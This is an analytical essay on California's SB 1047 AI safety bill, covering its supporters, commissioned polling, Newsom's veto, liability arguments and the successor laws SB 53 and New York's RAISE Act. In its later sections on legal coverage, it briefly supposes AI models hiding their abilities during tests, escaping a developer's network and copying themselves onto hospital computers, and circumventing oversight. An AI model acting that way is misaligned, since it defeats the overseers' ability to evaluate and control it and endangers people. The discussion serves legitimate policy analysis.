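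Other groups were thinking mainly about their own causes. ParentsTogether Action (2024) opened its letter to Newsom with children's safety, social media and gun violence. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has nearly two million members, also supported the bill. So did unions representing ironworkers and food workers, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The release does not give the unions' reasons, so their support doesn't show whether the wording mattered to them.

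AI company employees came closest to repeating the sponsors' case. In a statement covered in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), about 120 current and former employees warned of "expanded access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". But the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Talk of extinction is unlikely to have deterred either of them. The narrower wording may have mattered more to colleagues who were less worried, especially those whose employers opposed the bill.

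Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August. He had been warning about AI for at least a decade, and Hendrycks, who advised Musk's company xAI on safety, had spoken to him about the bill a few days before. His long-standing concern and his connection to Hendrycks explain his support well enough. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that his support was valuable to the sponsors because opponents were trying to portray the bill as the work of nanny-state Democrats, and Musk was plainly not one.

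Anthropic's change of position is evidence that the wording mattered little. The company had objected to earlier versions of the bill, and Fortune (2024) reported that it became more supportive after Wiener adopted several amendments Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", stopping just short of an endorsement. Those amendments mostly changed developers' duties and the state's powers, and left the list of harms largely unchanged.

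The best evidence in the wording's favour comes from Hollywood, where more than 125 people signed an open letter for the bill in late September. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reported that the comedian Adam Conover backed SB 1047 while dismissing talk of a robot uprising as fluff. Conover is the sort of supporter Calvin had in mind when he said that nobody had to find killer AI plausible. Yet Alexander thought the Hollywood letter showed more interest in existential risk than the union's letter had, and he described the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who also backed the bill, as a long-time effective altruist. A list of concrete harms let people with opposite views on existential risk support the same bill. But supporters also had to be asked, and Dean Ball credited Encode Justice with recruiting more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members.

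Few people described changing their minds about the danger itself. Nathan Robinson, editor of the socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, was one who did, and Alexander quoted him at length. Robinson had once dismissed much of what people said about AI, partly because some of it "resembled science fiction stories". By 2024 he was warning about engineered viruses and massive cyberattacks, as Wiener was. He said that using the technology had changed his mind, and did not mention how anyone had worded their warnings.

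### Who paid for the polls?

Both sides commissioned polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), and another co-sponsor's national organisation paid for YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the results of Bold Decision's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024).

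The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran three polls of its own, including *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July and *Poll* in early August. It then wrote a fourth with Ball, one of the bill's most persistent critics, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Sponsor | Sample and dates in 2024 | For | Against |
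|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters, 18–22 May | 77% | not given |
| AIPI | 1,000 Californians, 9 July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 1,000 California voters, 4–5 August | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters, 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, as reported by The American Prospect | Californians, late August | 70% | not given |
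| Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, 11–13 September | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters, 13–14 September | 62% | 25% |

### The sponsors' own examples

The Binder and YouGov questions were almost identical. Both described a bill that would require companies to test their most powerful systems and add reasonable safeguards if a test showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm. Both gave the same examples of such harm: "disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid, or creating biological weapons". Neither included an argument against the bill. Few people are likely to oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons, so results near 80 percent are not very informative.

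The campaign and its pollsters used the same wording. In the press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued on the veto, Gandhi warned of catastrophic harm and gave those three examples verbatim.

A co-sponsor also chose the more flattering of YouGov's two results. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) takes its 80 percent figure from a second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it and offered no "not sure" option. On the first question, 12 percent opposed the bill and 10 percent were unsure. On the second, 20 percent wanted Newsom to reject it. If nobody else switched sides, about four in five of the undecided voters chose rejection. The sample was also national, so most respondents could not vote in California.

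The same release mentions a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75 percent of the state's Latino voters supported the bill. Distrust of technology companies, rather than the wording, could explain all these results. Two-thirds of respondents in Binder's survey did not trust the companies to pay enough attention to safety, and people who think that will probably support mandatory testing whichever disaster the pollster mentions.

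AIPI's July question was fairer. It mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons but also gave the opponents' arguments, including the charge that supporters were "fear mongering", and 59 percent still supported the bill. AIPI then asked about each part of the bill separately, the closest any of these pollsters came to testing the wording. Support was 74 percent for safety measures against "hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety", 73 percent for an emergency shutdown capability, and 67 percent for tests of whether a model was capable of "catastrophic harm". So "catastrophic" did not raise support above the level for ordinary safety language. It may not have lowered support either, since the questions covered different requirements and the margin of error was 5.2 points.

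Most surprisingly, only 6 percent of respondents opposed the shutdown capability, the requirement that critics associated most with rogue AI.

Support in AIPI's polls then rose from 59 to 65 to 70 percent in the weeks when the sponsors were disclaiming extinction most openly, but the rise shouldn't be credited to the disclaimers. Opposition also rose between July and early August, from 20 to 25 percent, so it seems more likely that people were making up their minds or that the samples differed somewhat. In the jointly written September poll, support was back down to 62 percent.

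### What happened when pollsters changed the question?

The Chamber of Commerce's question described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies", and businesses taking jobs out of California, but it did not mention any harm the bill might prevent. An earlier question in the survey had told respondents that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state. Only 28 percent supported the bill.

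Wiener told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", and a Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill called it "really badly biased". They were right about the start-ups, which the bill's cost threshold largely excluded. But the bill at that point would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener later removed.

Support in the Binder poll was 49 points higher than in the Chamber's. Wording can evidently change answers a lot when people know little about a bill. But the two questions had almost nothing in common, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from the list of harms and how much from the fines and lost jobs.

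The two polls' results also differed on who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent preferred the federal government and 25 percent the states. In the joint poll, which asked what California should do if Congress did not act, 47 percent wanted the state to take the lead and 34 percent wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

The joint poll is the most trustworthy, since Ball had good reason to object to a loaded question. In its wording, supporters cited cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents argued that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. Respondents supported the bill by 62 percent to 25. After they heard further arguments from each side, including that lawmakers should concentrate on current harms, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent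 people on each side, the result was 48 to 33. The sponsors' case stayed ahead against good objections, but its lead shrank from 37 points to 15 as people heard more, although the later questions also asked something slightly different.

### Would extinction have polled worse?

The pollsters who found majorities for SB 1047 referred to catastrophic harm or the sponsors' examples in their questions. None reported asking a similar group about the same bill using extinction as the example instead of blackouts and viruses. AIPI was an obvious candidate to make this comparison because it describes its purpose partly as reducing "the risk of extinction", but it asked about cyberattacks and biological weapons in its SB 1047 polls.

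A proper test would randomly assign people to read either the extinction description or the mass-casualty one, and keep the rest of the question the same. The sponsors may have done this privately before they settled on their message. Their published polls show that the concrete version was popular, but they would also need evidence that the extinction version was less popular to show that dropping it won support.

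Later surveys suggest that the testing requirement was popular in its own right. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, surveyed 1,601 California adults in the summer after the veto and found that Californians thought government should require companies to test their most advanced systems and produce detailed plans for preventing harm. Views differed only slightly between the parties. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, reported that 56 percent of people it polled in California Republican Jay Obernolte's congressional district opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. The group was fighting Obernolte's bill at the time, so its figure deserves the same caution as the sponsors' polls.

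### Did Newsom reject the danger or the method?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mostly to the bill's method. He agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He explicitly disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve" and with those who thought the state had no role in national security risks from AI. Like the sponsors, he called the harm the bill addressed "catastrophic", and he never mentioned extinction.

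Newsom had two main objections. He wrote that the bill, by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

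Wiener complained that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Alexander went further in Astral Codex Ten, putting the number of people who wanted the bill rejected because it spared small models at "zero". Newsom's two objections are compatible, since a law could demand more of dangerous uses and less of harmless ones, whatever the size of the model. But such a law would cover the small companies that opponents had spent the summer trying to protect, so it is fair to doubt that Newsom wanted one.

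Newsom's acceptance of the danger also had limits. He asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, by which he presumably meant evidence about how their abilities were developing. He praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and mentioned he had just signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". Ng and Lofgren had used much the same contrast against SB 1047. Wiener replied that any suggestion the bill lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd", and welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real. That reading was generous, because although Newsom agreed that AI posed real risks and listed threats to critical infrastructure among the current ones, he did not say he expected a model to help anyone build a biological weapon.

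The sponsors' wording may have helped here. Newsom could have justified his veto by calling the bill science fiction, but he made a point of rejecting that argument. He might well have rejected it anyway, because he already took the subject seriously. In September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, he had ordered state agencies to study how AI could threaten California's critical infrastructure.

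### Lobbying, open models and the price of a veto

Many supporters thought the veto message was a pretext. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the veto to an industry pressure campaign, and Olle blamed the "enduring power and influence" of technology companies. OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Andreessen Horowitz had hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, according to The American Prospect. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday dinner in breach of the state's COVID rules. After the dinner led to a campaign to recall Newsom in 2021, the investor Ron Conway gave $200,000 to help defend him and rallied other technology figures. Astral Codex Ten reported that Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047 too.

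All this is good evidence that opponents had access to Newsom and that he had reasons to listen, but it is not evidence of what they told him or whether that changed his decision.

The dispute over open models is even harder to weigh. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open development, repeated its objections while Newsom was deciding, saying the bill put undue burdens on open-source AI. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, had made a similar case in an article that Pelosi and the congressional opponents cited. Newsom did not mention open source in his veto message, but the same day he announced a group of AI advisers and named Li first.

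Describing the danger differently would have done little to relieve whichever of these pressures counted most. A company that expects to have to pay for audits or keep its model's weights private has the same complaint whether the bill is about extinction or blackouts. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Public support gave Newsom little reason to resist. The sponsors counted more than 4,000 calls to his office in September, in a state of about 39 million people. In AIPI's July poll, 52 percent of Californians wanted him to sign the bill and 14 percent wanted a veto. But the most common answer when AIPI asked how a state legislator's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote, given by 47 percent, was that it would make no difference.

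## What did the wording give up?

The sponsors can point to few votes or endorsements that their choice of examples clearly won, so the drawbacks of that choice matter. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has argued most directly that it had drawbacks. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he used SB 1047 as an example of AI safety advocates being "far too cowardly in their communication". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has explained why lawsuits cannot deter the largest AI disasters, though he was not writing about the sponsors' wording. The other drawbacks are inferences from the bill's text and its critics' demands.

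### How much spending does a $500 million disaster justify?

Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model and, by Calvin's estimate, another $1 million to $9 million complying with SB 1047. If the only harm at stake is a $500 million blackout, compliance pays for itself when the tests and safeguards lower the chance of the blackout by at least their cost divided by the loss, which is 0.2 percentage points for $1 million and 1.8 for $9 million.

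Calvin told 80,000 Hours that "a few percent risk of a really bad outcome" was worth some spending. If the risk from one model were 3 percent, cutting it by a third would justify spending $5 million. But if the risk were 0.1 percent, compliance could not pay for itself even if it eliminated the danger. Wiener had conceded in May that the next generation of models "probably won't" have the abilities in question, so a sceptic could easily have chosen the lower figure.

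This sum leaves out deaths. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, a figure Daniel Filan used when interviewing Weil for AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). At that value, the risk reduction needed to justify the same $1 million to $9 million falls quickly as the harm grows.

| Harm prevented | Value | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout, no deaths | $500 million | 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points |
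| 1,000 deaths | $10 billion | 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 1 to 9 in 10 million |
| 8 billion deaths | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 80 billion to 1 in 9 billion |

The last row understates the value of preventing extinction because it ignores everyone who would have been born later. By choosing examples that began at $500 million, the sponsors seem to have passed up the figures that made the strongest cost-benefit case for their bill. This is an inference from the numbers, and neither side appears to have made the argument during the campaign.

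The loss was probably small, because $500 million was a minimum and the bill also covered larger harms. The sponsors often talked about engineered viruses, and the risk of one that killed a million people would justify spending a few million dollars on tests even if compliance lowered that risk by less than one in a million. Nobody could measure a change that small, so adding extinction would have made no practical difference to the case for the tests.

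Arguments from tiny probabilities also annoy people. One reader of Soares's essay reported that critics of effective altruism often think effective altruists want them to worry about AI because of a small chance of something terrible, and see this as a trick. Soares agreed that such arguments do damage, and would not have used them anyway, because he thinks the chance of disaster is large.

### Why can't lawsuits deter the largest disasters?

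Tort law, which lets people sue over accidents and other private wrongs, works well for car crashes. The injured person sues, the careless driver pays, and other drivers have a reason to slow down. Weil wants AI developers to face the same pressure, but he told AXRP that some harms are "practically non-compensable". After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. After a somewhat smaller disaster, the courts might not be working, and even if they were, the company might not have enough money to pay.

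A disaster far too small to threaten extinction could still bankrupt a company. Weil said insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, enough to cover 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. He wrote in the magazine Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

If a developer could pay at most $20 billion, including its insurance, a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $20 billion accident gives it an expected loss of $20 million. If the accident would instead kill a million people, the public's expected loss is $10 billion, with each life valued at $10 million, but the developer's is still $20 million. Its managers might die in a large enough disaster, which gives them some reason to be careful, though Weil doubts they would feel that as strongly as the deaths of eight billion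 people.

This is a serious problem because, as Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues, most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. The sponsors' $500 million figure helped hide the problem, since a large AI company could pay for a blackout that did that much damage. If the sponsors had talked about extinction, senators would have had an obvious reason to ask what good a fine would do.

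Weil would charge companies for near misses, in which a model causes a modest accident that could have been much worse. In an example he gave AXRP, the chance that the model would kill a million people was one in 10,000, and the chance that it would wipe out humanity was one in a million. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the smaller disaster and 8,000 from extinction, or about $1 billion and $80 billion at $10 million a death. Extinction is a hundred times less likely but makes up almost 99 percent of the total. Weil would recover the whole sum through punitive damages, spread over the cases where victims survive and can sue.

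SB 1047 would have fallen far short of this, since the largest fine for a first violation involving a $100 million model was $10 million. The bill's final text also allowed punitive damages, but under the state's ordinary rules. Weil says current law usually requires malice or recklessness for such damages, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages.

He admits that his own proposal has a weakness, which is that it depends on smaller accidents happening first. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepted that companies might work to eliminate those accidents without doing much about the catastrophe itself. He would therefore set the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely.

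However, the bill aimed to prevent disasters rather than rely on lawsuits afterward. It banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, required developers to be able to shut models down, and let courts issue orders before anyone was hurt. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) defends lawsuits as the most direct answer to the risks that AI companies impose on other people. In the AXRP interview, he said their main advantage is that the government does not have to know how to make a model safe. He would accept safety rules if they did not displace ordinary lawsuits, and SB 1047 expressly left existing legal duties in place.

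### Could the sponsors have asked for licences or a halt?

Extinction would leave nobody to sue, so the state has a stronger reason to decide beforehand whether a company may take that risk. The risk of extinction can therefore justify licensing, or even a halt to development. A halt is harder to defend as a way to prevent a $500 million loss.

An expensive pause is much harder to justify without the risk of extinction. Suppose a pause costs a developer $10 billion in lost business. To break even, it would have to prevent twenty $500 million blackouts, or reduce the risk of a virus that killed a million people by 0.1 percentage points. If the pause protected against extinction, lowering the risk by about one in eight million would be enough. So extinction matters much more in an argument for expensive measures than in an argument for SB 1047's tests.

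The claim that the wording ruled out such measures is an inference, and a doubtful one for licensing. Governments license nuclear power stations and medicines without claiming that either could end humanity. Wiener told Lofgren that licensing would be "overly invasive", and pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended it to Congress. If Altman could recommend licensing, Wiener could presumably have done so too without mentioning extinction.

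The Assembly committee had also come close to licensing in June, when it proposed compulsory certificates using much the same list of harms. But its staff had warned of human extinction in the same analysis, so they may have had extinction in mind when they proposed the stricter rule.

Weil's more recent proposals show what a law designed around extreme harms might contain. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk where he would defend strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. SB 1047 contained neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance.

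### What about harms with no single incident?

In January 2025, four months after the veto, Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden disaster. In their account, AI might slowly replace people as workers, officials and makers of culture. Governments and companies that no longer needed people would then have less reason to serve them. No AI system would have to rebel or break the law for this to happen.

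It would have been very hard to bring a case under SB 1047 over a gradual loss of human control. Over fifteen years, for example, companies might hand most of their decisions to AI systems, the state might automate policing and benefits, and voters might gradually find that elections change very little. The Attorney General would have had to use the catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" and show both that the harm was as severe as mass casualties and that a particular covered model had caused or materially enabled it. Each developer could have replied that its customers had freely chosen the product and that its competitors had sold them similar ones.

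Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, reaches much the same conclusion about lawsuits in general. He doubts that lawsuits can deal with "structural harms", such as AI-generated misinformation, or with long chains of causes. For example, a developer might publish details of how it trained a model, helping weaker competitors catch up, which would push the leading companies to hurry and take less care. Weil thinks it would be neither feasible nor fair to make the first developer pay for whatever followed. The sponsors may have left out slow harms for similar reasons, but this is an inference from the bill's text.

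But different wording would hardly have solved the problem. A definition that mentioned the permanent loss of humanity's prospects would have covered gradual disempowerment in principle, but a judge would still not have known which developer to blame or what precaution it should have taken. Other bills could also address slow harms. AB 2930, which Wiener mentioned to Lofgren, would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' effects. It was mainly about discrimination, but it suited slow harms better than a law about weapons and blackouts.

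The sponsors may have lost more in public understanding than in legal coverage. A senator who heard only about viruses, power cuts and automated crime would have had little reason to ask about the slower danger. The list of harms also did nothing to prompt discussion of safety research. Weil notes that private companies have too little incentive to pay for this research, because anyone can use the results, and he suggests prizes and public subsidies. CalCompute could have helped researchers, but the sponsors mostly promoted it as a way to spread access to computing power.

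### Loss of control before a crime

SB 1047's definition of critical harm covered loss of control only when a model committed a serious crime, so it would not have covered a model that only hid its abilities during tests. If that model then committed a serious crime once nobody could stop it, a court could no longer do anything useful. This is also an inference from the bill's text, and the developer's other duties make the gap less worrying.

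Those duties went further than the sponsors' speeches suggested. A developer's safety protocol had to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use a model to "create another covered model" in a way that might lead to critical harm. That is close to the fear of AI systems building more capable successors, which the press releases did not list among the dangers. The developer might also have had to report the escape of a model's weights even if no one had been hurt yet.

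Supporters could therefore say that the same duties would help against several kinds of disaster. A company can use a shutdown system to stop a model that is helping a terrorist or ignoring its instructions. Tests for hacking ability are useful whether a person or the model itself would do the hacking.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody could shut down every copy of a dangerous model once its weights were public. He still supported the bill, and thought its main addition to existing law was letting outsiders read companies' safety plans and test results.

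A reader discussing *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* agreed that published safety plans were probably the bill's main contribution to reducing existential risk, but worried that companies could write them misleadingly. For instance, a company whose model could do original AI research might make this sound routine, and an official checking whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks might not notice.

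### Evidence for each item on the list

When a campaign names three specific dangers, opponents can ask for evidence of each. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had caused mass casualties or created weapons. She added that developers did not yet have standard tests to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

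Wiener's reply to Lofgren shows how hard it was to defend every harm on his list. Nearly all his evidence concerned biological and similar weapons. He gave no comparable evidence for attacks on the power grid or the banks, and he did not discuss crimes by autonomous models. An unsympathetic reader could conclude that he had supported only one part of the list.

Requiring every danger to be serious enough to justify the bill would have been too strict a test, because one such danger was sufficient. If three independent disasters each had a 2 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be nearly 6 percent. Showing that each disaster was unlikely was therefore not enough to dismiss the bill.

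The sponsors would also have found the risk of extinction harder to prove. A researcher can compare the plans of biology students who have a model with those of students who have only the internet, but no similar experiment can show whether AI will kill everyone. Listing specific harms invited demands for evidence, but tests could meet those demands, and some companies' tests had become less reassuring by 2025.

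Lofgren still called the risks "existential," so the sponsors had to defend the dangers they had listed and also answer for existential risk, which they had left out.

### Did the sponsors' caution make them look dishonest?

Soares, who is friends with some of the people who helped draft SB 1047, advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for rules strong enough to prevent it. He thought a bill that responded to the possible death of everyone with something like annual safety reports was bound to seem "fishy", because people would sense that its backers were not saying what they really thought.

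His summary of SB 1047 is unfair because he says the bill more or less required annual safety reports, and leaves out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. But his main point doesn't depend on that summary. Many people whose greatest fear is extinction would find it odd to spend most of a campaign talking about power cuts.

As evidence, Soares cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established technology companies from new ones. Soares thinks these reactions show that politicians saw an attempt to regulate a normal industry and missed the warning about extinction. But the remarks he quotes are about regulation in general, and Cruz and Vance might have said the same about a bill whose first sentence mentioned extinction.

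He also describes a dinner with an elected official, where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a much bigger worry. The story suggests that advocates sometimes underestimate what politicians will listen to, though one dinner is weak evidence of how a legislature would vote.

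The response to Soares's book is better evidence. He and his co-author approached about seven national-security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had praised SB 1047 for dealing with near-term risks, gave a qualified statement. One of the bill's drafters told Soares that the endorsements were changing the drafter's view of what people in Washington would accept.

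But that drafter still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been blunter, since an argument that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023. Soares admits that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public, and state legislators vote in public.

Before the veto, some critics accused the bill's backers of hiding their real motives. After it, an Astral Codex Ten post described SB 1047 as a bill about existential catastrophes and also insisted that supporters had not adopted "any rhetoric we considered dishonest". Both statements could be true, because Calvin had said only that people did not need to believe in killer AI to support the bill, and advocates can argue from practical concerns without hiding their deeper beliefs. The Center for AI Safety had published its views on extinction and quoted them to a Senate committee, so concealment is too strong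 a word for most of what it did. Hendrycks's claim that the bill was not drafted by people focused on "distant future scenarios" is harder to defend.

Soares's best argument is that if an advocate spends a year warning a legislator about biological weapons and then says that AI is likely to kill everyone, the advocate may seem to have been holding something back, and the legislator may trust both warnings less. A sponsor who mentioned extinction once, politely, and then moved on to the shared concerns would have avoided this problem and given up fairly little. Soares allows for this approach, since he says that advocates can state their real fear and still work with people who do not share it.

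A blunter, stronger bill might have died sooner. Calvin doubted that anything stronger could pass, and SB 1047 had only just enough Assembly votes when the roll closed. Astral Codex Ten complained that the largest companies had ignored the concessions, which suggests that some opponents would have fought any version equally hard. But Anthropic became more supportive after the August amendments.

Soares doesn't really dispute the political forecast. In a discussion under his essay, he recalled telling the drafters that his approach would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he admitted hindsight might have coloured his memory. Like Soares, Calvin thought a failed bill could prepare the way for a later one. He told 80,000 Hours that political support grows with use, like a muscle, and that Wiener had needed at least three attempts to pass a simple bill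 about car break-ins. But Calvin wanted a failed bill to leave behind a tested text and a larger coalition, while Soares wanted it to leave legislators talking about extinction.

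## Which parts of the wording did later laws keep?

Newsom signed another AI safety bill by Wiener, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version in March 2026. Like SB 1047, both laws define the danger as large-scale deaths and damage, and neither definition mentions extinction. But both now include a model evading its developer's control, which SB 1047's definition left out.

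### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

SB 53 replaced the term "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

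New York's RAISE Act was initially closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 kept the term "critical harm", according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. Governor Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace all of it with California's law, SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she and the act's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, reached a compromise that used much of California's text. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies SB 53's definition almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

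| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties", no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | $500 million, except for weapons | $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help |
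| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime by a model acting alone | Any target, but only by a model acting alone |
| Other crimes by a model acting alone | Yes | Yes | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Evading control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Catch-all for other grave harms | Yes | No | No |

SB 1047 would have left courts to decide how many deaths were enough, but the later laws set a number. If a model controlling vehicles deliberately killed twelve people, the deaths would fall below the threshold in either state. SB 53's threshold was 100 people earlier in 2025, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and lawmakers halved it before passing the bill.

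SB 53 uses the $500 million figure for a different purpose, as the annual revenue above which a developer counts as "large" and has the fullest set of duties. It also keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the $100 million training cost.

### What happened to the power grid?

In 2024 Wiener often gave the example of someone using AI to shut down the power grid, which mostly falls outside the later laws' definitions. SB 53's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It would not cover an attack in which hackers directed a model at every step, even if they blacked out half of California and hundreds of hospital patients died. SB 1047 would have covered that attack if the model had given the hackers precise instructions.

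It could be hard to determine whether people meaningfully supervised a model during an attack. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people did only a small share of the work. If a similar attack caused $2 billion in damage, the developer could argue that people had supervised the model, and the state would have to show that their supervision was not meaningful.

The new definition is broader in one way, because an attack by a model acting alone no longer has to involve critical infrastructure. An AI agent that broke into a chain of clothing shops by itself and caused $1.2 billion in property losses would count.

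Without SB 1047's catch-all, the state has no provision to use against a gradual loss of human control, which the words "single incident" exclude anyway. Those words also weaken the case against the developer of a model that commits a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each. The $2 billion total would be twice the new threshold, but the developer could argue that each fraud was its own incident.

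SB 53 may have improved the rules on biological weapons. SB 1047's exclusion for public information could have exempted a virus built from textbook facts. SB 53 excludes information only if the public can get it "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. The state could argue that a textbook is not substantially similar in form to a model's advice on a failed experiment.

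### Loss of control enters the law

SB 1047's legislative findings gave only weapons as examples of the threat. SB 53's findings refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and "loss of control" as examples.

Wiener could attribute this language to Newsom's own advisers, which made it hard for the governor to dismiss as science fiction. Wiener's statement in a California Senate floor analysis quotes the governor's working group, which Newsom had announced on the day of the veto, on the same three dangers.

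The same analysis lists SB 53's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Secure AI Project. The list does not include the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the only SB 1047 co-sponsor known for warning about extinction. So the language about runaway AI became more explicit in a bill that group did not sponsor. Some connection remained, since Nathan Calvin, the advocacy arm's senior policy counsel in 2024, later became Encode's general counsel.

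The clause on evading control applies regardless of what a model intended. SB 1047 had required an autonomous model's conduct to match a crime that depends on a person's state of mind. Suppose a model escapes from its developer's network, copies itself onto hospital computers to get more computing power, and accidentally disables equipment that keeps 60 patients alive. It might be impossible to determine the model's intent, but the new clause would still apply because the model evaded control and the incident killed more than 50 people.

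An escape that hurts nobody still doesn't meet the definition of a catastrophe. New York also kept the clause, but dropped the examples from its findings, which mention only "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks".

### From reasonable care to disclosure

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its audit and shutdown requirements, and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care," but findings impose no duties.

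Instead, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of how much outsiders took part in them. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from its own internal use of its models.

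That last duty comes closest to addressing fears of runaway AI. The published framework must cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" inside the company, before any customer has used it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's amended law has almost the same disclosure duties but kept the 72-hour deadline.

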